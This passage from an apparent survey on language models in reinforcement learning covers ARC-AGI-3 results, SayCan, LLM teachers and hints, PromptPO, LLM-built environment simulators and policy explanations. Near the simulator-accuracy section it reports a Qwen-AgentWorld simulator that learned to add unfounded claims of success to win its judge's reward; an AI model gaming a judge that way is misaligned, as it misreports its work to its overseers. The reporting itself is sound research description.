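On the adapted setup at maximum effort, the September model also used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. Frontier models tended either to fail to understand how a game worked or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more exploratory moves than people even after they could solve the games.

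These results do not carry over to every reinforcement learning problem. The games are deterministic, have fixed goals and do not advance until the player acts, so the benchmark does not test decisions made under time pressure or with noisy outcomes. Model size also matters. Several smaller or faster models that ARC Prize listed in October and November scored below 6%, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and Inkling 2 Small at 2.6%. A designer who needs millions of decisions would probably want a model of this kind. However, a purpose-built system can do much better without relying on a frontier model accessed through an online service. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and that all the winning solutions are open source and run offline.

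### Proposing actions that a value function checks

A language model may know what a task requires without knowing what a particular robot can do at that moment. SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) describe in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gets these two kinds of knowledge from separate places. The robot has a list of trained skills, each with a short description. The language model estimates how likely each skill is to be a useful next step, and a learned value function estimates how likely the robot is to complete it from its current state. SayCan multiplies the two:

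$$\text{score}(\text{skill}) = p(\text{skill is useful} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{skill succeeds} \mid \text{state})$$

If a skill's reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, its expected return is its probability of success, so a value function can supply the second factor.

Suppose the DoorKey agent had three trained skills and stood in the first room with empty hands. The scores might be:

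| Skill | Useful next step | Likely to succeed now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Pick up the key | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the green square | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The agent would go to the locked door if it used only the language model's scores, but it goes to the key because SayCan multiplies each score by the skill's estimated chance of success. SayCan then adds the chosen skill to the prompt and scores the list again, until the option "done" gets the highest score.

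The check removes sensible steps that the robot can't carry out, but it doesn't remove feasible steps that are pointless, because the value function has no information about the instruction. The system also can't choose a skill that isn't on its list. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) reports a 74% execution success rate for SayCan on long manipulation tasks and notes that the system can't improve the skills it starts with. A follow-up system, Inner Monologue, feeds scene descriptions and reports of success or failure back into the prompt, so the model can change its plan when, for example, the robot fails to grasp an object.

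SayCan calls the language model once per skill and leaves the motor commands to the skill's own policy. This makes it much easier to run on a physical robot than a system in which the language model chooses every movement.

### Teaching a student and then withdrawing

In a third design, the language model advises a small policy network only during training. LLM4Teach, from *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023), adds a term to the student's loss that grows when the student disagrees with the teacher:

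$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda_t\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[-\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\Big]$$

π_T is the teacher's policy, π_θ is the student's, and λ_t sets the weight of the advice at time *t*. Suppose that, at the locked door with the key in hand, the teacher gives "toggle" a probability of 0.9 and "move forward" 0.1. A student that gives them 0.2 and 0.5 has a disagreement of 1.52. If it moves to 0.6 and 0.2, the disagreement falls to 0.62. The student can make this improvement before it has ever reached the green square, which is why the method suits sparse rewards. The weight λ_t falls to zero as training goes on, and from then on only the environment's reward shapes the policy. In the MiniGrid tests, the students ended up better than their teacher.

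instructRL uses a similar term for a different purpose. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, wanted agents that cooperate with people in games such as Hanabi, in which players give each other hints about cards that they can't see themselves. Many conventions for giving hints work equally well between two trained agents, but a human partner will expect a particular one. The person states it in words, and a language model turns the instruction into a probability for each action. The PPO version maximises

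$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,p_{\text{LM}}(\cdot \mid s, \text{instruction})\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the language model's. A lasting pull towards the model's choices is useful here because the reward alone can't decide between equally good conventions.

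The same pull does harm when the advice is wrong. The formula that explained the rise in wrong-drawer failures applies to a single decision here, with the language model's probabilities replacing the old policy's and each action's expected return replacing the reward. Suppose the language model puts 90% on the worse of two actions, whose expected return is lower by 0.2. The student then picks the better action only 14% of the time with λ = 0.5, 45% with λ = 0.1, and 86% with λ = 0.05. A designer who wants the highest return should therefore reduce λ to zero, as LLM4Teach does, while one who wants a particular style of play may prefer to keep it above zero.

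### Hints that the agent can ignore

The language model has less control if its advice is just another input. Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, extended the agent's observation *o* to

$$o' = \{o,\; h,\; h_{\text{avail}}\}$$

Every *k* steps, a language model receives the grid as a text map, the agent's recent actions and the task, and suggests an action *h*. The flag *h_avail* is 1 on these steps. On all other steps, the agent gets a neutral value in place of *h*, and the flag is 0. PPO trains the agent as usual, with no penalty for disagreeing with a hint, so the agent has to learn from its rewards when the hints are worth following.

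Jain and Grossmann tested this on three BabyAI tasks, with a hint every five steps. They also replaced the language model with BabyAI's own planner, which always gives a correct hint. Some agents received the mission sentence as an additional input. Final success rates were:

| Task | No hints | No hints, with mission | Hints | Hints, with mission | Perfect hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
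| Open a door | 74.2% | 75.9% | 75.0% | 77.9% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object at a described location | 17.2% | 15.9% | 29.5% | 20.4% | 42.1% |

The largest gain, from 17.2% to 29.5%, comes from a comparison that favours the hints. The language model received the mission but the agent without hints did not, so a hint could reveal which object to fetch. When both agents received the mission, the gain shrank to 4.5 percentage points. It's unclear why the agent with hints did worse when it also received the mission. Hints more clearly sped up learning on the easiest task, where the agent reached 50% success after 120,000 frames with hints and 1.08 million without them.

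On the hardest task, even perfect hints led to only 42.1% success. Better advice would therefore help, but the agent also has to learn to use it and to act sensibly on the four steps between hints. Spacing the language model's hints ten steps apart reduced success from 29.5% to 18.9%. However, a run of five million frames with a hint every five steps requires a million calls to the model, which Jain and Grossmann describe as the method's main limitation.

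Other systems use the model to produce something more general than an action. *LLM-Explorer* (Hao, Song and colleagues, 2025) periodically shows the language model a sample of the agent's recent behaviour, and the model returns a probability distribution for the agent's future random exploration. The paper reports an average improvement of up to 37.27% on Atari games and MuJoCo, a set of simulated robot tasks. A poor suggestion can waste exploration, but the learning algorithm still determines what the agent learns from it.

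### Writing the policy as a program

A program can give the model complete control over the policy without any calls while the agent acts. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026), a system called PromptPO uses Gemini 3 Pro in place of a reinforcement learning algorithm. It works in rounds:

1. Gemini receives Python descriptions of the states and actions, together with the code of the reward function. It gets no description of how actions change the state.
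2. It writes a function that will summarise each episode, for instance by computing the average of a quantity that affects the reward.
3. It writes ten candidate policies, each a Python class that takes an observation and returns an action.
4. The system runs all ten in the environment and keeps the one with the highest return.
5. Gemini compares that policy with the best ones from earlier rounds, writes a few sentences about how well it did, and uses this record to write the next candidates.

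The loop resembles Eureka's, except that the model writes the policy itself instead of a reward. Testing a candidate therefore takes only a few episodes, whereas Eureka has to train a policy with PPO on each candidate reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill compared PromptPO with the best of several standard algorithms in each of 19 environments, using three random seeds:

| Environments | Number | PromptPO against the best standard algorithm |
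|---|---|---|
| Random gridworlds | 5 | Same return from far fewer steps, but neither solved two of them |
| Maze with a rolling ball | 1 | Same return from fewer steps |
| Meta-World robot-arm tasks | 4 | Fewer steps on all four and a higher return on one |
| Simulated insulin dosing, pandemic rules and traffic | 3 | Fewer steps on all three and a higher return on insulin and traffic |
| MuJoCo | 6 | Lower return on four, fewer steps on one, and a similar return from more steps on one |

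PromptPO matched or beat the best standard algorithm in 15 of the 19 environments and needed less than a tenth of the steps in 11. The 15 include the two gridworlds that neither PromptPO nor the standard algorithms solved, and without them the count is 13 of 17.

The gridworlds were meant to test whether PromptPO could work in an environment that the model had not seen in its training data. Each is a ten-by-ten board with walls, cells that sometimes hold the agent in place, cells that may send it back to the start and cells that end the episode with a penalty. Gemini received the board as numbers, without being told what each number meant. Without being asked to plan, it wrote policies that estimate the effects of the cells from experience and then plan a route with a standard method such as value iteration, which computes the value of every cell. Its knowledge of algorithms could thus compensate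 for its unfamiliarity with the board.

In the two unsolved gridworlds, the agent earns the goal's reward only if it first visits two special cells in the right order. DoorKey also requires a fixed order, with the key before the door, but its objects have familiar names. Neither PromptPO nor the standard algorithms discovered the rule in the unsolved gridworlds. When Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill explained the rule in the prompt for one of them, PromptPO found a nearly optimal policy.

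Test results can be misleading when the model is already familiar with the environment, as the maze shows. Without internet access, Gemini reproduced the default maze's layout, which appears in the environment's public documentation, so its policy could head for the goal without exploring. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill therefore used a new map for the result in the table. Most of the other environments are also public, and Gemini may have learned useful information about them that is harder to detect.

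The comparison is uneven in other ways. Gemini could read the reward function, while the standard algorithms had to learn about it from the rewards they received. But the step count favors the standard algorithms by leaving out tuning, which for PPO meant trying 81 configurations on each gridworld. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill compared a pretrained system with learners that start from nothing because practitioners can choose between them. The comparison fairly tests which method needs fewer steps, but not how much PromptPO would help in an environment unlike any in Gemini's training data.

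The approach is more clearly limited in MuJoCo, where actions are torques, the turning forces at each joint, and a walking robot has to coordinate several of them many times a second. In Meta-World, an action sets how far the robot's hand moves, which is much easier to reason about in words. For both, Gemini wrote proportional controllers, which push harder the further the robot is from its target. These work well for reaching a drawer handle but apparently not for running. Redefining the actions may therefore help more than further prompting.

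Kumar applies a similar idea to robots with cameras. After each episode, the coding agent Claude Code examines images and a log of the attempt, then rewrites the robot's controller. In one case it traced a failure to a reversed sign in the formula that converts camera pixels into positions, an error that a score alone would not reveal. The system reached 100% success on two simulated manipulation tasks and 91% on a third, cube stacking, where the agent identified that the gripper was touching the target cube but did not find a way to avoid this.

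Direct play and programming also overlap. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code during ARC-AGI-3, the model wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, added rules for combat and patrols, and checked the program's predictions against the screen. A model that plays well may do so partly by building a small planner, which a designer could then keep and run without the model.

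### Faults and how to find them

Invalid actions are the easiest fault both to measure and to hide. A model that answers in free text can name an action that doesn't exist. GLAM's fixed list of actions prevents this, but still allows useless choices such as "pick up" in front of a blank wall. If the software replaces every unreadable answer with a default action, the agent may just appear to hesitate. The log should therefore have separate counts of unreadable answers, default actions and actions that changed nothing. Generated programs need similar protection. Kumar's system limits the size of every movement and returns to the last working controller if a new one fails.

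A model that explores too little can look confident. Schmied and colleagues found that language models often settled on the best option they had tried so far and left others untested, while small models tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in the prompt. The problem shows when the agent stops trying new actions or reaching new states while its return is still low. Occasional random actions, or a bonus for untried ones, can help. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the best current models have largely overcome this problem in deterministic games. Bandits are harder in one respect, because their rewards are noisy and a single bad outcome does not show that an option is bad.

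A model can also work out the right action and then not take it. In the bandit experiments, Schmied and colleagues had a Gemma 2 model work through a standard exploration formula before choosing. Its reasoning was correct 87% of the time. When the reasoning was correct, the model still picked the option the formula recommended in only 21% of cases, and the one with the best average so far in 58%. More reasoning would not fix this, though fine-tuning on the reward narrowed the gap between reasoning and action. To detect the problem, a builder can have the model state the best action at the end of its reasoning and count how often it takes a different one.

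Errors of understanding need a different remedy, so it helps to separate the two kinds. Jain and Grossmann did so by checking 30 hints by hand. The model had read the map correctly in 76% of them, and when it had, its suggestion followed from its reading 84% of the time. Overall, 73% of the hints were optimal. With only 30 examples these figures are rough, but they suggest trying a clearer description of the map first. Jain and Grossmann had already compared four ways of describing it and chosen the most reliable.

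A simulator that pauses while the model runs may hide the effect of slow decisions. A controller that runs 20 times a second has 50 milliseconds for each decision. If the model takes two seconds to answer, 40 control steps pass and the scene may have changed. A builder can test for this by keeping the simulator running while the model computes and comparing the success rate with that of the paused version. The usual solution is to call the model less often, either once per skill, as in SayCan, or between episodes, as in Kumar's system. Some robot systems, such as GR00T N1, instead pair a slow vision-language model that interprets the scene with a fast policy that controls the movements.

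A student can keep its teacher's bias even after the advice has faded, because it has mostly visited states the advice led to and may have no experience of a better route. If a teacher always recommends exploring the left side of the room first, the student may still turn left long after λ has reached zero, because it gets rewards often enough that way and rarely tries the right. A training curve that rises sharply as λ falls suggests that the advice was holding the student back, but a flat curve does not rule out a lasting bias. A more reliable test is to train a few students without the teacher, or with a different one, for longer if necessary, and compare their returns and routes. For an agent that receives hints, the builder can also set the availability flag to 0 throughout an evaluation. If performance collapses, the agent still depends on the language model and will need it after deployment.

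## Using the model as generator of simulated experience and explanations

Most of the methods described so far need the real environment to respond to each action. On a live website those responses can be slow, and some actions, such as deleting a record, are permanent. A language model used as a generator can simulate the environment during training and explain the trained policy afterward. Its text is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong, so a designer has to check the simulated responses against the real environment and the explanations against the real policy.

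### Training on imagined steps

A simulated episode has the same form as a real one. The agent chooses an action, and the simulator *M* returns a predicted next state and reward:

$$(\hat{s}_{t+1},\, \hat{r}_{t+1}) = M(\text{task},\, s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t)$$

The agent then acts on the predicted state, and the two steps repeat until the episode ends. PPO or a similar algorithm updates the policy from the simulated episode as it would from a real one.

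The simulator needs the whole history because the latest observation rarely contains everything needed to predict what happens next. Suppose a DoorKey agent picked up the key four steps ago and now toggles the locked door. The correct prediction is an open door and a reward of 0. If the simulator fails to account for the key, it returns a locked door, and the agent may learn that having the key doesn't help.

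There is little reason to simulate DoorKey with a language model, because the game's own code runs much faster. There is a stronger case for simulating the websites and office software that some agents use. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) describes an attempt to train agents directly on WebArena, a set of realistic websites that researchers host themselves. The team could run only four sessions at once and had to restart the servers by hand, and the benchmark's checker scored some tasks incorrectly.

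### DreamGym

DreamGym trains agents inside a simulator made by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1. The simulator represents states as short texts. For a shopping site, it lists the products and buttons on a page and leaves out the surrounding HTML, which makes predictions shorter and easier to learn.

Before each prediction, the simulator writes out its reasoning about what the action would do. To teach it this, Chen and colleagues took recorded steps from real environments and had a stronger language model explain why each action led to the state that followed. They then fine-tuned Llama to produce both the explanation *R* and the next state:

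$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(R \mid s, a, c) - \log P(s' \mid s, a, R, c)$$

Here *c* is the rest of the prompt, including the history and a few similar past steps. To find those steps, DreamGym turns the current state and action into a vector and searches a store of past experience for the closest matches. The store starts with real recordings and grows as the agent trains in simulation. The simulator can copy facts from the store, but it could also repeat mistakes saved there.

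The same model invents new tasks. The agent attempts each existing task *n* times, and DreamGym computes the variance of the rewards:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar{r})^2$$

Chen and colleagues call this "reward entropy", but the formula is a variance. With rewards of 0 or 1 and eight attempts, *V* is 0.25 for four successes, 0.11 for one success, and 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A high value therefore marks a task that the agent can do, but not reliably. The model writes harder variations of these tasks, and a cap on the share of variations ensures that the original tasks are still used.

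Chen and colleagues tested DreamGym on WebArena, on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They trained three small language models as agents, using PPO and GRPO, a variant that replaces the value function with a comparison between several attempts at the same task. Average success rates over the three agents were:

| Benchmark | Algorithm | 80,000 real steps | Simulated steps only | Simulated steps, then 5,000 real ones |
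|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GRPO | 64.4% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| WebShop | PPO | 64.1% | 61.2% | 67.9% |
| ALFWorld | GRPO | 72.0% | 66.5% | 74.4% |
| ALFWorld | PPO | 67.0% | 61.3% | 67.4% |
| WebArena | GRPO | 6.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| WebArena | PPO | 6.3% | 11.8% | 12.7% |

Training only on simulated experience came close to real training on WebShop, but did worse on ALFWorld for every agent and both algorithms. Adding 5,000 real steps closed the gap, and the combination beat training on 80,000 real steps in nine of twelve comparisons across the two benchmarks. This is the most useful result for a designer because it suggests using a small amount of real interaction at the end of training.

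The WebArena results are harder to interpret. The paper's text gives success rates above 30%, but its results table lists 9.1% to 14.5%. The test has 165 tasks, so the smallest gain, from 7.3% to 10.0%, is only four or five tasks. The agents trained on the real sites also had to work with the four-session limit and the faulty checker. DreamGym seems to help when real training barely works, but the comparison gives little evidence of how it would perform against a well-run real environment.

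The phrase "simulated steps only" also omits the real data used to train the simulator. Chen and colleagues used 3,600 to 5,200 recorded episodes per benchmark, or 36,000 to 52,000 real steps at their estimate of about ten steps per episode. Many of these steps came from existing demonstrations, which take less effort to obtain than new interaction. With a simulator trained on only 10,000 steps, the WebShop agent still achieved a success rate of over 50%.

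Removing the reasoning lowered success on WebShop the most, from 63.9% to 55.8%. Success fell to 57.3% without new tasks and to 59.2% without the store of experience. On WebArena, removing either the reasoning or the new tasks cut success from 13.3% to 7.3%, about the same as training in the real environment.

### A prompted simulator and a purpose-built one

Simia, introduced in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, uses OpenAI's o4-mini as its simulator without training it. The model receives the tool descriptions, the expected response format, the history and one example episode. It generates each response and also decides at the end whether the agent succeeded, and combining these two roles carries risks.

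The clearest test used OfficeBench, a set of tasks using applications such as email, calendars and spreadsheets. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B practised on tasks with one application and was tested on tasks with two or three. On two-application tasks, its success rate rose from 57.8% to 64.7% with simulated practice and to 60.8% with practice in the real environment. On three-application tasks, it rose from 27.3% to 34.5% with simulated practice and to 28.6% with real practice.

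The simulator may have trained the agent better than the real software did because its error messages were more helpful. When the agent made a scheduling mistake, the real software returned a fixed failure message, while o4-mini generated one that identified the problem, an overlap between the meeting and a lunch break. Gains were smaller on τ²-Bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service. Reinforcement learning added 1.7 and 2.7 percentage points for two agents already trained to imitate simulated episodes.

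*Qwen-AgentWorld* takes the opposite approach and trains large models specifically to simulate environments. The training data include more than 10 million recorded episodes from seven domains, such as search, terminals, software engineering and Android. The Qwen team tested the larger model (397 billion parameters) as a simulator for OpenClaw, which was absent from its training. OpenClaw is a platform for agents that handle tasks like email and file management. The simulator generated 4,000 practice environments from a small pool of real episodes, and practice in them raised an agent's scores on two benchmarks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. Training the simulator for the job made a large difference, since the scores were only 66.7 and 47.8 when Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, was the simulator.

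The simulator's instructions also affected how much the agent improved. In one experiment, the agent had to use tools from several online services. Practice in an uncontrolled simulation changed its score on the Tool Decathlon benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5. When the simulator was told to introduce specific difficulties, such as intermittent errors and incomplete results, the score rose to 36.1. On MCPMark, another tool-use benchmark, the agent went from 21.5 to 24.6 without these instructions and to 33.8 with them. The instructions also specified the final state that each task required, so part of the gain may come from this information rather than from the added difficulties.

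For search, the team had the simulator generate fictional worlds, such as one with a 2029 ranking of smartphones that do not exist. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to search. It is also less likely to mistake invented facts for real ones. After 60 training steps in these worlds, a 35-billion-parameter agent's score on WideSearch, which tests real web searches, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained for the same number of steps with a live search engine reached 45.6.

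Training also changed how many pages each agent opened per task. The simulator was instructed to leave the full answer out of its search snippets, and the agent trained with it went from 2.5 pages to 4.0. The agent trained on live search went from 2.5 to 1.5, because real snippets often contained enough information. The comparison is therefore better evidence for making the environment deliberately harder than for making it accurate.

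### Writing the simulator as code

A language model can also write the simulator as a program, which then runs without it. For DoorKey, the rule for toggling could look like this:

```python
def toggle(state):
    if state["facing"] == "door":
        if state["door"] == "open":
            state["door"] = "closed"
        elif state["door"] == "closed" or state["holding"] == "key":
            state["door"] = "open"
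    return state
```

A program like this stores the fact that the agent has the key, so later steps can't lose it. It takes very little compute to run, and a designer can test it by replaying recorded steps and looking for the first one where its output differs from the record. A mistake in the code will recur every time, so it is easier for the agent to exploit and for the designer to find. The maze program that GPT-6 Astra wrote in ARC-AGI-3 was partly a simulator of this kind.

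EnvScaler, a system from 2026, automates this approach for tool-using agents. Its environments include a fund management system and a login service. Each tool is Python code that reads and changes a stored state, so the same call in the same state gives the same result, apart from values such as the time.

Code works poorly where nobody can write down the rules, as with web search results or a customer's reply. In such cases, a program can keep the state and apply the rules that do exist while a language model writes only the open-ended text. This is a sensible compromise because language models make many mistakes when they update the state themselves.

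### How often the predicted state is wrong

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured these mistakes with 400 samples from 167 EnvScaler environments. Each sample gives a language model the full state, a tool call and the tool's code. The model has to predict the message the agent would receive and list every change to the state. A program applies those changes and compares the result with what the real code produced. The task is easier than full simulation in one respect, because the model doesn't have to work out the current state from the history.

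Liu and colleagues tested seven models, at first with their reasoning modes switched off. The table shows how often the models predicted the state exactly. The last two columns combine all samples in which something changed.

| Model | No change | 1–2 changes | 3–6 changes | 7–12 changes | Any change | Any change, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 22% | 8.5% | 4% | 10.0% | 19.0% |
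| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 46% | 17% | 24% | 23.0% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 40% | 17.5% | 26% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 48% | 17.5% | 18% | 22.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 40% | 12% | 16% | 17.3% | 19.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 50% | 16% | 22% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 44% | 14% | 28% | 21.3% | 22.0% |

When nothing changed, the models were right 97.5–100% of the time in every subgroup. With one change, they were right 36–72% of the time, and with five changes, at most 4% of the time. Results were similar on a larger set of 1,300 samples, with 53–81% correct for one change and 1–6% for five. Reasoning nearly doubled DeepSeek's accuracy but made little difference to the other models. The benchmark does not cover newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

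The number of changes is only a rough guide to difficulty. Several models did better on calls with seven changes than on calls with five or six, because some of the seven-change calls repeat one simple change, such as marking each day in a date range as blocked. The hard cases involve different kinds of change in different places. Models often missed side effects, such as a new entry in a log.

Exact matching is also a strict test because some tools record the time of the call, which no model can predict. Such values were involved in 23–28% of the failures with three or more changes, so most of those failures must have another cause. A 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 6,000 examples got 45.3% of all 400 samples right, against 42.3% for the best of the seven, but it also did very poorly on calls with five or six changes.

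### When the message is right and the state is wrong

One sample calls a tool that verifies a one-time password. The real code changes five fields: it marks the verification as complete, records the time, updates the attempt, marks the password as used and updates the session. Six of the seven models predicted the correct message, but none predicted the correct state. DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM-5 failed to set the verified flag and the time. Qwen predicted changes to all five fields but was 34 seconds off on the time, which is probably a harmless error.

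The missing flag could do more damage. The agent reads that verification succeeded and goes on to the next step. If a later tool checks the flag, it will reject the user the agent just verified. The agent then gets a low reward for a correct sequence of actions and can't tell why from the earlier message.

When DeepSeek, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini made an error in a state with three or more changes, the message was still exactly right in 50–64% of cases. A designer who checks only the simulator's messages would miss these errors.

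Other errors affect the message. In one sample, the agent adds three wildlife sightings with valid coordinates. GPT-5.4, Gemini and GLM-5 reject them for an invalid latitude, an error that the real code does not return. An agent trained on such responses could learn to avoid an action that works.

Training a simulator with a language model as judge can make its messages more convincing without making them more accurate. During training, the Qwen-AgentWorld simulator learned to add claims that an operation had succeeded and that every field was correct, which raised its score. The team reduced the problem partly by basing a tenth of the reward on automatic checks of correctness.

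### Does the simulation have to be realistic?

DreamGym argues that agents don't need a perfectly realistic environment, as long as the experience is varied and informative and actions have sensible consequences. Results from Simia and Qwen-AgentWorld partly support this, since agents learned well from unusually helpful error messages and from invented smartphone rankings. But those departures from reality left the link between actions and consequences largely intact. EnvSimBench found errors in that link, and DreamGym's argument does not justify ignoring them. DreamGym's own bound on the damage from simulation grows with errors in rewards and transitions.

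Both sets of results can still be right. EnvSimBench counts a state as wrong if any field differs, including fields that no later step uses, whereas DreamGym predicts only what the agent would see. DreamGym's simulator also learned from recordings of the environment it imitates, while the seven models in EnvSimBench had no such training.

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of five text environments, found that this last difference can be large. Given three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the exact next state in ALFWorld 77% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 99.9% after training on 40,000 recorded episodes.

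Li and colleagues then tested whether whole episodes hold up. They had seven language-model agents act inside the simulator, replayed the same actions in the real environment and counted how often the replay succeeded. Dividing this by the agents' normal success rate gives a consistency ratio, where 1 means that actions chosen in the simulator worked as well as actions chosen in the real environment. With the Qwen simulator, the averages were:

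| Environment | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulator | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The simulator worked well in environments governed by a limited set of rules. It did worse on WebShop, where it had to invent the results of each product search. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for an agent based on GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to almost 1. A designer who can't simulate one part of an environment may therefore be able to keep that part real and simulate the rest.

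The agent's behaviour mattered as well. In TextWorld, the weakest agent, GPT-4o-mini, succeeded every time in the simulator but in only 69% of replays. The simulator had learned from episodes played by the stronger GPT-4o, and weaker agents try things that GPT-4o rarely does. When Li and colleagues trained another SciWorld simulator on the same number of episodes, but drawn from four agents, GPT-4o-mini's consistency ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81.

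This is a concern for reinforcement learning because an agent usually starts out weak and tries many odd actions. If the simulator has seen only expert play, its predictions will be least reliable early in training. Recordings of failed and random behaviour can help, and DreamGym's training data included some. Li and colleagues did not train agents by reinforcement learning inside their simulators, so their replays don't test how accurate a simulator remains once the agent is rewarded for exploiting its errors. A designer can check for such exploitation by periodically replaying the agent's most successful simulated episodes in the real environment during training.

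A simulator can also help after training. In WebShop, a purchase ends the episode and the agent can't undo it. Li and colleagues had agents simulate the purchase first and complete it only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks, the success rate rose by 1 to 6 percentage points for six agents, and from 17.7% to 33.3% for GPT-4-turbo. More checks did not always help.

Learning to predict an environment may also make a model a better agent. When the Qwen team trained a 35-billion-parameter model only to predict the next observation, its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. Li and colleagues found that training a model this way before reinforcement learning improved the final results in ALFWorld and SciWorld.

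### Explaining a policy in words

A trained policy is usually a neural network, and its weights tell a person little about why it acts as it does. A language model could simply look at an action and suggest a reason, but it would have to guess. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, give it more to work with. Their method needs only the agent's states and actions:

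1. It trains a decision tree to imitate the policy. A decision tree picks an action by asking a series of simple questions about the state. To cover the tree's own mistakes, the method also collects states that the tree reaches and trains it on the action the policy would take there.
2. For the action in question, it follows the tree from the top to the final choice and records each question and answer. This list is the *decision path*.
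3. It turns the path into text and adds it to a prompt with a description of the environment and some examples. The language model then writes the explanation.

For DoorKey, a path might be "door locked: yes; holding key: no; key to the left: yes; action: turn left". The language model could turn this into "The agent is turning left to fetch the key because it needs to unlock the door", adding the purpose to the facts in the path.

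Zhang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where a medic treats victims and an engineer clears rubble. Both could follow a "rescue" strategy, which prioritizes clearing rubble and treating victims, or a "search" strategy, which prioritizes exploring the rooms. In situations where both strategies lead to the same action, GPT-4 correctly identified the search strategy in 90% of cases when given the decision path, but never when given examples of the agent's past states and actions instead. It tended to assume that an agent in a rescue task would follow the rescue strategy.

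Explanations based on the decision path also contained far fewer hallucinations, or false statements. Giving GPT-4 examples of past behaviour sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it no information about behaviour, apparently because it answered more cautiously without that information.

The path covers only the questions behind the current action, so it may not help predict the next one. When an agent using the rescue strategy was about to reach an immediate goal, GPT-4 predicted the following action correctly 40% of the time when given the path and 75% when given examples of past behaviour, though each percentage comes from only 20 cases. The method also needs states with named features, so it can't explain a policy that works directly from images.

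### Why a convincing explanation can be wrong

In a study with 29 participants, explanations based on the decision path helped people predict the agent's next action. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high as with no explanation, and about 14 times as high as with explanations based on examples of past behaviour. The results did not differ significantly from those with explanations by a human expert. The two ratios suggest that people predicted less accurately with the example-based explanations than with no explanation.

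However, participants did not recognise the bad explanations. They showed no significant preference for path-based explanations over those based on past behaviour. In interviews, some said that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it might fit another agent. Participants also could not reliably detect hallucinations. User ratings are therefore a poor test of whether an explanation is true.

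Even an explanation without hallucinations can misdescribe the policy, because the language model explains the decision tree, which only imitates the policy's actions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the explanation matches how the policy actually decides. They measured accuracy on hand-written agents whose intentions they knew, but a trained network has no known intentions to check an explanation against.

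In DoorKey, a tree can imitate a trained network's actions while following a different rule. Suppose the network heads for the key whenever the agent's hands are empty. The tree might learn to head for the key whenever the door is locked. Every normal episode starts with the door locked and the agent's hands empty, so the tree and the network choose the same actions. The language model then explains that the agent heads for the key because the door is locked. This explanation sounds right and matches everything the agent has done.

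To test the explanation, a designer can start the agent with empty hands and an unlocked door. If the explanation is right, the agent will ignore the key and go through the door, but this agent will fetch the key anyway. The same test works for any explanation that names a feature of the state as the reason for an action. The designer changes that feature, keeps the rest of the state the same and checks whether the action changes.

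## Counting what each role costs

Using a language model to simulate an environment reduces the number of steps taken in the real one, but every simulated step requires a call to the model. The other roles involve similar tradeoffs. The computation needed for calls can differ by a factor of more than a thousand, mostly because some systems call the model much more often than others. Some methods call the model rarely but train dozens of policies, so training can require more computation than the calls.

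### A formula for the total

$$C = N\,(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}) + C_{\text{train}} + C_{\text{env}} + C_{\text{deploy}}$$

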